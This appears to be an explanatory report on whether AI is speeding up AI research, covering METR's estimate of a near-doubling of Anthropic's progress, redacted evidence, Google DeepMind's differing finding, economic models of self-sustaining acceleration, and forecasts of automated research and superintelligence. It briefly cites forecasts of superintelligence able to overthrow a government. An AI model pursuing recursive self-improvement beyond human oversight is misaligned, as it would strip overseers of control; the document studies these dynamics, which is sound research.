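At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Other developers may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide. A third possibility is that Anthropic really has accelerated more than its competitors.

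Combined figures can also mislead when companies progress at different rates. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up. In the same way, the best available models could start improving faster only because a company that was already improving quickly had taken the lead. METR avoids this problem when it compares Anthropic only with its own past.

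A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting change in pace. If models used to gain 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, they gain 19 points that year, as they would at 1.9 times the old pace, but they may gain only 10 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's public models could fit this pattern, with Mythos as the jump. Mowshowitz thinks the company's unreleased models rule out a single jump because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

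Those unreleased models are important evidence, but outsiders cannot test them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that even METR had limited access and relied on internal performance data. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents have been much weaker at open-ended research, and a benchmark index cannot show whether they are also improving twice as fast at it.

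Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result does not seem merely to confirm what they expected. He also says the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models could be improving faster because Anthropic had more chips, more staff or better luck. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

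*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. This figure follows from treating the causes as factors that multiply. If the whole speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Starting instead from the 1.4 for all developers would give an AI factor of about 1.3.

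Progress can also double in speed without much help from AI. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that progress on its index had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, when AI was not yet doing much of the research. That was roughly when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in 2025, and Todd lists chance, catching up from behind and an unusually large increase in compute as other possible causes of a short-lived rise. METR's estimate is still a guess, but a better one than an outsider's because METR could check some of these explanations against internal data.

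METR's figure could also understate the total speed-up compared with research done without AI, because AI may already have been speeding up research during the baseline period. METR compares the past year with a period that ended in October 2025, and Anthropic's engineers had been using Claude Code for several months by then.

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, but did not work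 on METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

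### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

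Outsiders can therefore check the speed of progress much more easily than its causes. They can compare the scores of released models with other benchmarks and try different methods of analysis, but they cannot examine the evidence behind the 80% estimate. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same data might well have reached a different figure.

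The same problem affects METR's conclusion that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so a reader cannot tell how METR weighed, for example, a shortage of chips against faster experiments.

Anthropic's reason is believable, because data showing which parts of training have improved most would help competitors decide where to invest. But the same data would let others test a claim with large consequences for safety. A second independent team could check METR's work under the same confidentiality rules without giving the details to competitors. Mowshowitz favours the stronger remedy of having the US Congress subpoena the full report.

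### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research, stating in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

The news site Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

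Google DeepMind's 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 80% because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of lines that Claude writes, even when an engineer directs and reviews the work. Google DeepMind's is the share of changes in which a person had some part. If an engineer tells an agent what to build and the agent writes every line, the change adds to both figures. The 88% also doesn't measure speed, since an engineer might spend ten minutes steering a change that used to take a day to write.

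The capability results are more alike. Both measure progress speed-up by comparing how fast an index is rising now with how fast it rose before. But the companies use different indices, and the public has no way to convert points on one into points on the other. METR also had more evidence, because it had a year of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Google DeepMind published its finding with the first of its Gemini 4 models, and a single score above the trend is weak evidence of acceleration, whatever its cause.

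The difference between the companies may also be real. METR considered and rejected more compute as an explanation at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind accepted it for Argon. Google's engineers mainly use its own Gemini models, although The Decoder cites a report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code. If Claude was better than Gemini at research and engineering during this period, Anthropic would have gained more from AI. The lower estimate for all developers' models fits this explanation but does not prove it.

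Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as AI helping researchers design networks, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said people would continue to oversee it.

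The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster schedule than before. But the models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive generations, so the faster schedule does not necessarily mean that the company's best model was improving faster. Kavukcuoglu also had new products to promote, and the published accounts of the interview include no measurement to compare with the October report.

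Still, both statements could be true. Suppose Google DeepMind's models used to gain 10 points a year on the index but would now gain only 7 without AI, because improvements are getting harder to find. If AI adds 3 points, the total is still 10, so the index shows no acceleration even though AI accounts for 30% of the year's gains. Comparing this year's gains with past gains therefore can't reveal AI's contribution. The company would have to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without AI, and METR's follow-up trial showed that many developers are now reluctant to work without it.

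In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work in practice, and propose other measures of automation and its effects. Comparable records of how researchers divide their time would be especially useful. If two companies reported the hours researchers spend steering agents, checking results and waiting for experiments, along with their models' scores on the same index, outsiders could start to tell whether one company's research had sped up more than the other's.

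## When faster research would sustain itself

If AI makes a company's models improve twice as fast, that speed-up could then grow, stay the same, or fade as discoveries get harder. It would grow by itself only if each improvement in AI helped research enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their test is whether AI could keep speeding up progress with no growth in other inputs, such as human researchers and training compute.

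### What progress is made of

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (usually written *A* by economists). If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute, or a better one with the same compute. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute has doubled, so models improve faster when effective compute grows faster.

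Better algorithms come from research, which takes labour and compute for experiments. People or AI systems can do the labour, but AI systems also need compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that people use the word "compute" to mean computing power for training the final model, for running experiments and for running AI researchers. A company with enough chips to run a million AI researchers might not have enough to test their ideas.

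### Cotra's calculation

Cotra has worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's rate of progress, as METR's assessment roughly suggests. Suppose algorithms and training compute normally contribute one unit of progress a year each. Doubling the total to four units without adding chips any faster would take three units from algorithms, so they must improve 3 times as fast. If algorithms normally supplied two thirds of the progress, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

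Published growth rates lead to similar results. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 to 10 times. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, algorithms account for 42% to 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and would have to improve 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour *L* and experiment compute *K* matter equally, research output is

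*R* = *L*^½ × *K*^½

With *K* unchanged, doubling *R* takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

That range applies to the start of the acceleration. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs an uplift of about 10 times, and notes that its staff informally report about 12 times with the company's internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because they would get in each other's way.

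The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging but fragile. People judge their own speed-up poorly, as METR's 2025 trial showed, and the calculation is very sensitive to the powers. If labour had a power of one third instead of one half, tripling *R* would take 27 times as much labour.

### If labour cannot replace compute

Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, so enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for one:

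*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At ρ = −1, it becomes

*R* = 1 / (½/*L* + ½/*K*)

Let *L* and *K* both be 1 today, so *R* is also 1. If *K* stays at 1 and labour becomes unlimited, the term ½/*L* disappears and *R* reaches 2, so algorithms can never improve 3 times as fast, however many researchers the company has. This is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on experiments that AI cannot speed up.

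The table shows how much depends on ρ when compute is fixed and the weights are equal.

| ρ | Highest possible research speed-up | Labour uplift needed for a 3-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | 9 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 42 |
| −1 | 2 | Impossible |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the function with ρ = −0.2. At that value, the ceiling would hardly matter for the first few years' worth of progress. At ρ = −1, it would already matter, because even with unlimited labour, algorithms would improve only twice as fast and models 1.5 times as fast. If AI has come close to doubling Anthropic's progress, ρ = −1 with equal weights must be wrong. But if AI has sped up progress only 1.3 times, as the figures for all developers suggest, those values fit quite well, since they would imply a labour uplift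 of 4, which is what Anthropic's staff reported in March.

The equal weights are as questionable as the exponent. If the same function described a company with today's chips and a single, rather slow researcher, counted as *L* = 1, then adding a thousand excellent colleagues could at most double the company's progress, which is absurd. A ceiling of 2 makes sense only for a company that is already about as short of compute as it is of labour, and outsiders don't know whether any AI company is in that position.

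### Evidence on substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how easily labour replaces compute. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. Labour and compute are good substitutes if companies respond to a 1% change in their relative price by changing the ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%. The percentage change in that ratio for a 1% change in relative price is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

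Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Counting calculations gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. The other measure was the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

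The data are too weak to choose between the two, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, though the two figures may use different definitions.

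Whether faster research would sustain itself depends in practice on how far researchers can rely on small experiments. If AI found better ways to extrapolate from them, a company could test many more ideas on the same chips. But some ideas work only at large scale, and small experiments would miss them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change, because the answers it predicts are too close for a manager to tell apart. With compute fixed, doubling labour speeds up research 1.41 times under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times at ρ = −1. With ten times the labour, the speedups are 3.2 and 1.8 times.

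### The condition for acceleration

A standard formula for research progress, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies, is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*k*

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. The exponent *k* measures how much additional research speeds up progress. At *k* = 1, doubling the research doubles the rate of progress, and *k* is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly discoveries get harder. At *b* = 0, a constant amount of research would make *A* grow by the same percentage every year. When *b* is positive, that percentage falls as *A* rises.

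Now suppose AI does all the research, and that doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and substituting *A* for *R* gives

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*b*+*k*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(*k*−*b*)

The growth rate rises with *A* only if the return to research, *k*/*b*, is greater than 1. For example, if *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes about 71% as long as the one before. If *b* is 1 instead, every doubling takes the same time. If *b* is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so models keep improving but more and more slowly, even though AI does all the research.

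A shortage of compute makes the condition stricter. If experiment compute is fixed and matters as much as labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the AI researchers raises *R* by only 41%. *R* then grows with the square root of *A*, so *k*/*b* must exceed 2. If labour's exponent is one third, the ratio must exceed 3. At ρ = −1, *R* cannot pass its ceiling, so acceleration can last only if *b* is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative *b* implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then start an explosion.

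### Estimates of the return to research

Most published estimates of *k*/*b* come from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of research papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1.

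Papers are a crude measure of research because language models use ideas from computer vision and AI companies publish only some of their work. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated the ratio from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers, and got about 0.96. They estimated that compute accounts for two thirds of research inputs. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the relevant ratio would therefore be a third as large if experiment compute stopped growing, which would put all their estimates below 1.

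In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast progress would be without that correction. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging the three fields gave *k* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

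The figure of 17 months is not a forecast. It depends on the size of the exponents as well as their ratio. Halving both would leave the ratio unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. A *k* of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu assume that *k* is at most 1. If the calculation continues for two more months, *A* becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that the formula breaks down at such extremes, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips have a maximum speed.

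The historical data could make the ratio look too high or too low. Chips and algorithms improved together, so some gains credited to research may have depended on the extra chips, which would make the true ratio lower. But most estimates leave out post-training and better harnesses, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, both of which would make it higher.

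### How much each better model has to add

Cunningham and colleagues also cover the period before full automation, when AI only helps. In their July 2026 paper, which Parker Whitfill co-wrote, acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third to 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

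Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI later made staff four times as productive, as they reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. The real figure may be even lower. If compute matters as much as labour, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research output, which is a gain of about 4% per point.

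An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point, though. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

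The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute. Some algorithms have given large gains only in large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might run out of improvements it could use. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

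### Three loops

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or taking over the whole production of chips and factories. These feedback loops differ greatly in speed and in how much human labour they need.

| Loop | Time for one round | Human labour it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Days to months | Possibly none in research; people still run the data centres |
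| Chip design | Around a year or more | Factory staff, builders and technicians |
| Full production | Several years at present | Tens of millions of people today, fewer if robots replace them |

The software loop is the fastest because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. A large training run can take three months or more, but developers can also improve an existing model through post-training. The loop could also have an enormous workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use none of its chips to serve customers.

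Those researchers would still share a fixed supply of computing for experiments. Better chip designs could increase it, but only as fast as existing factories can make the chips. Full production would remove that limit by adding factories, equipment and power stations. It is the only loop that could eventually run without human labour, though at present it needs the most. People can also block it. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

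The slower loops could determine whether the fast one sustains itself. Suppose *k*/*b* is 1.4, and labour and experiment compute matter equally. With a fixed number of chips, the ratio has to exceed 2, so the software loop fades. If chip production could grow as fast as *A*, the ratio would only have to exceed 1, and progress would accelerate. But it would accelerate only as fast as factories could expand chip production, which would give people much more time to react.

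A slower economic loop already connects the three. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips. This speeds up progress without automating anything, but it depends on workers throughout the supply chain and on investors who expect to profit.

### Lambert's case for losses

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to building models without starting a fast loop of self-improvement. In his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he says such a loop needs models that can keep improving themselves, gains that get bigger each time, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

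Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* had this trouble with mathematics.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches, but that is little evidence of how well it will pick the higher ones. Similarly, AI could cause a spurt of progress that ends when it has used up the improvements it can find.

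Lambert's second reason is that agents are hard to use in large numbers. One researcher can benefit from three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. His third reason is that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he expects this to slow progress only slightly.

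The loop can still accelerate if a constant share of the agents' work is wasted. Suppose half is wasted, so 10,000 agents do the work of 5,000 and 20,000 do the work of 10,000. *R* still grows in proportion to *A*, and the condition is still *k*/*b* > 1, although the loop starts more slowly. Lambert's argument works if the wasted share grows with the number of agents, so that 20,000 do the work of only 7,000, for example. He claims that it does, which is plausible for identical copies working in parallel. It is less plausible if algorithmic gains go into making each agent faster or more capable, because a faster agent doesn't have to coordinate with more agents.

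Some of the friction could also shrink as models improve. People find it hard to invent 300 tasks a day, but an AI manager might not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research with a share of tasks that only people can do, which gets smaller as AI gets better. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI, but Lambert argues that adding workers will help less and less. A reader of his essay replied that models will produce almost unlimited useful training data in mathematics and then in coding, which would overcome the growing complexity. This reply is more convincing for subjects where results can be checked automatically than for decisions about which large experiment to run.

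The disagreement is partly about terminology. METR's note lists Lambert among those who reserve "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while others use the term for any feedback at all. Lambert agrees that models already help to improve themselves, and he expected 2026 to bring a big step forward. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with his view if it is a one-time gain. The gain in research productivity per index point would test his view more directly. If he is right, it should fall over the next several models as agents run out of easy improvements. If faster research is starting to sustain itself, it should rise past the threshold.

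## Forecasts of AI systems that build their successors

Published forecasts of when AI will build its own successors range from early 2027 to the 2040s and beyond. Forecasters disagree about the evidence, and they are also predicting different events. One is a demonstration in which an AI system trains a better version of a small model from start to finish. Another is full automation of research at a leading company. The most demanding is automation of all work, including work in chip factories and data centres.

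### AI research without people

In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. This would mean an AI system that could plausibly build its successor autonomously. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. Frontier models may take longer because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on each one.

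Clark argued from public evidence that AI could already do much, perhaps all, of the engineering involved in building AI systems. Clark thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to, since most progress comes from routine engineering. There was little evidence at the time that AI could be creative. A team had used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and considered only one of its 13 solutions interesting.

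AI has become far better at mathematics since then. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours. Earlier in the year, Patel, a podcast host, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

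The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand things. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A friend of Patel's at an AI company thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for methods that a company can test only in a full-size training run.

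The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed dates. Its members are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In their forecast of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest influence on both of these predictions was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

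According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

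### AI that surpasses every expert

On 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes this as an event that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself gave 10–20% over the next three years for a loop that continues for many orders of magnitude, in which AI improves software with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

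AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | AI can build its successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
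| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers alone are better than the best people without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | The same | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Todd, November | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
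| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo, November | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel, November | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

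### How much the definitions explain

One person could consistently hold both Clark's 60% forecast and Erdil's 20% forecast. Suppose AI can surpass every expert only after it has automated its own research. If AI has a 60% chance of automating its research by the end of 2028, and then a one-in-three chance of surpassing every expert before the same deadline, the chance of both is 20%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different odds for the same event by the same date because they disagree about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a lot and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil thinks the evidence for such a powerful feedback loop is too weak to justify much confidence in it. Erdil still expects progress to continue, and predicts that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and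 control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. METR's findings give no direct reason to think that an automated researcher would soon master everything else, which may require data from many other fields. Someone who gave that second step a one-in-three chance before METR's assessment could therefore keep that estimate, even if they now expect AI research to be automated much sooner. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 35–65% depends on both steps happening quickly.

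Clark and Erdil appear to disagree mostly because they are forecasting different events, but that explains very little of the apparent disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Forecasts also cannot be compared when nobody has stated the event precisely. For example, a company with no human researchers might still employ people to approve spending, and forecasters could disagree about whether that counts as research without people.

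### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Until this year, the AI Futures Project mainly extrapolated METR's time horizons. This method uses the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon at which AI could do the job in question, which is mostly a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for automated coding from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the forecast date for automated coding forward by more than six months.

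The current horizon is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from the bottom of that range to the top takes 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. These estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between the two kinds of task. Nobody knows which of these horizons matters most for building a successor.

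### Extrapolating company data

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They used it to date an "automated coder", which is good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* the uplift at that point and *d* the number of months in which *U* − 1 doubles, the wait is

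months = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of *U* = 2, a required uplift of *U*\* = 20 and a doubling time of *d* = 5 months. *U* − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. But today's uplift is poorly known. The forecast moves to autumn 2027 if the starting value is the 4-times uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, and to spring 2030 if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound after METR's follow-up trial.

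The speedup that staff report has since risen to 12 times. Tadepalli notes that this figure comes from informal polls that people answered with emoji on Slack, a workplace chat program. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI really made each researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up frontier AI. The 98% is consistent with assuming that making researchers 7 times faster is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many.

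OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking how fast they feel. But the 1.3 figure leaves out everything that GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025, already contributed.

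Todd extrapolated from a different kind of company data. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. According to Patel, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

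The forecast date depends heavily on the curve used. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% about a year after that. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 92% in February 2027. Two points are not enough to tell which curve is right. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise, so even at 100%, people could still be choosing and supervising all the work.

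### Growth models and judgement

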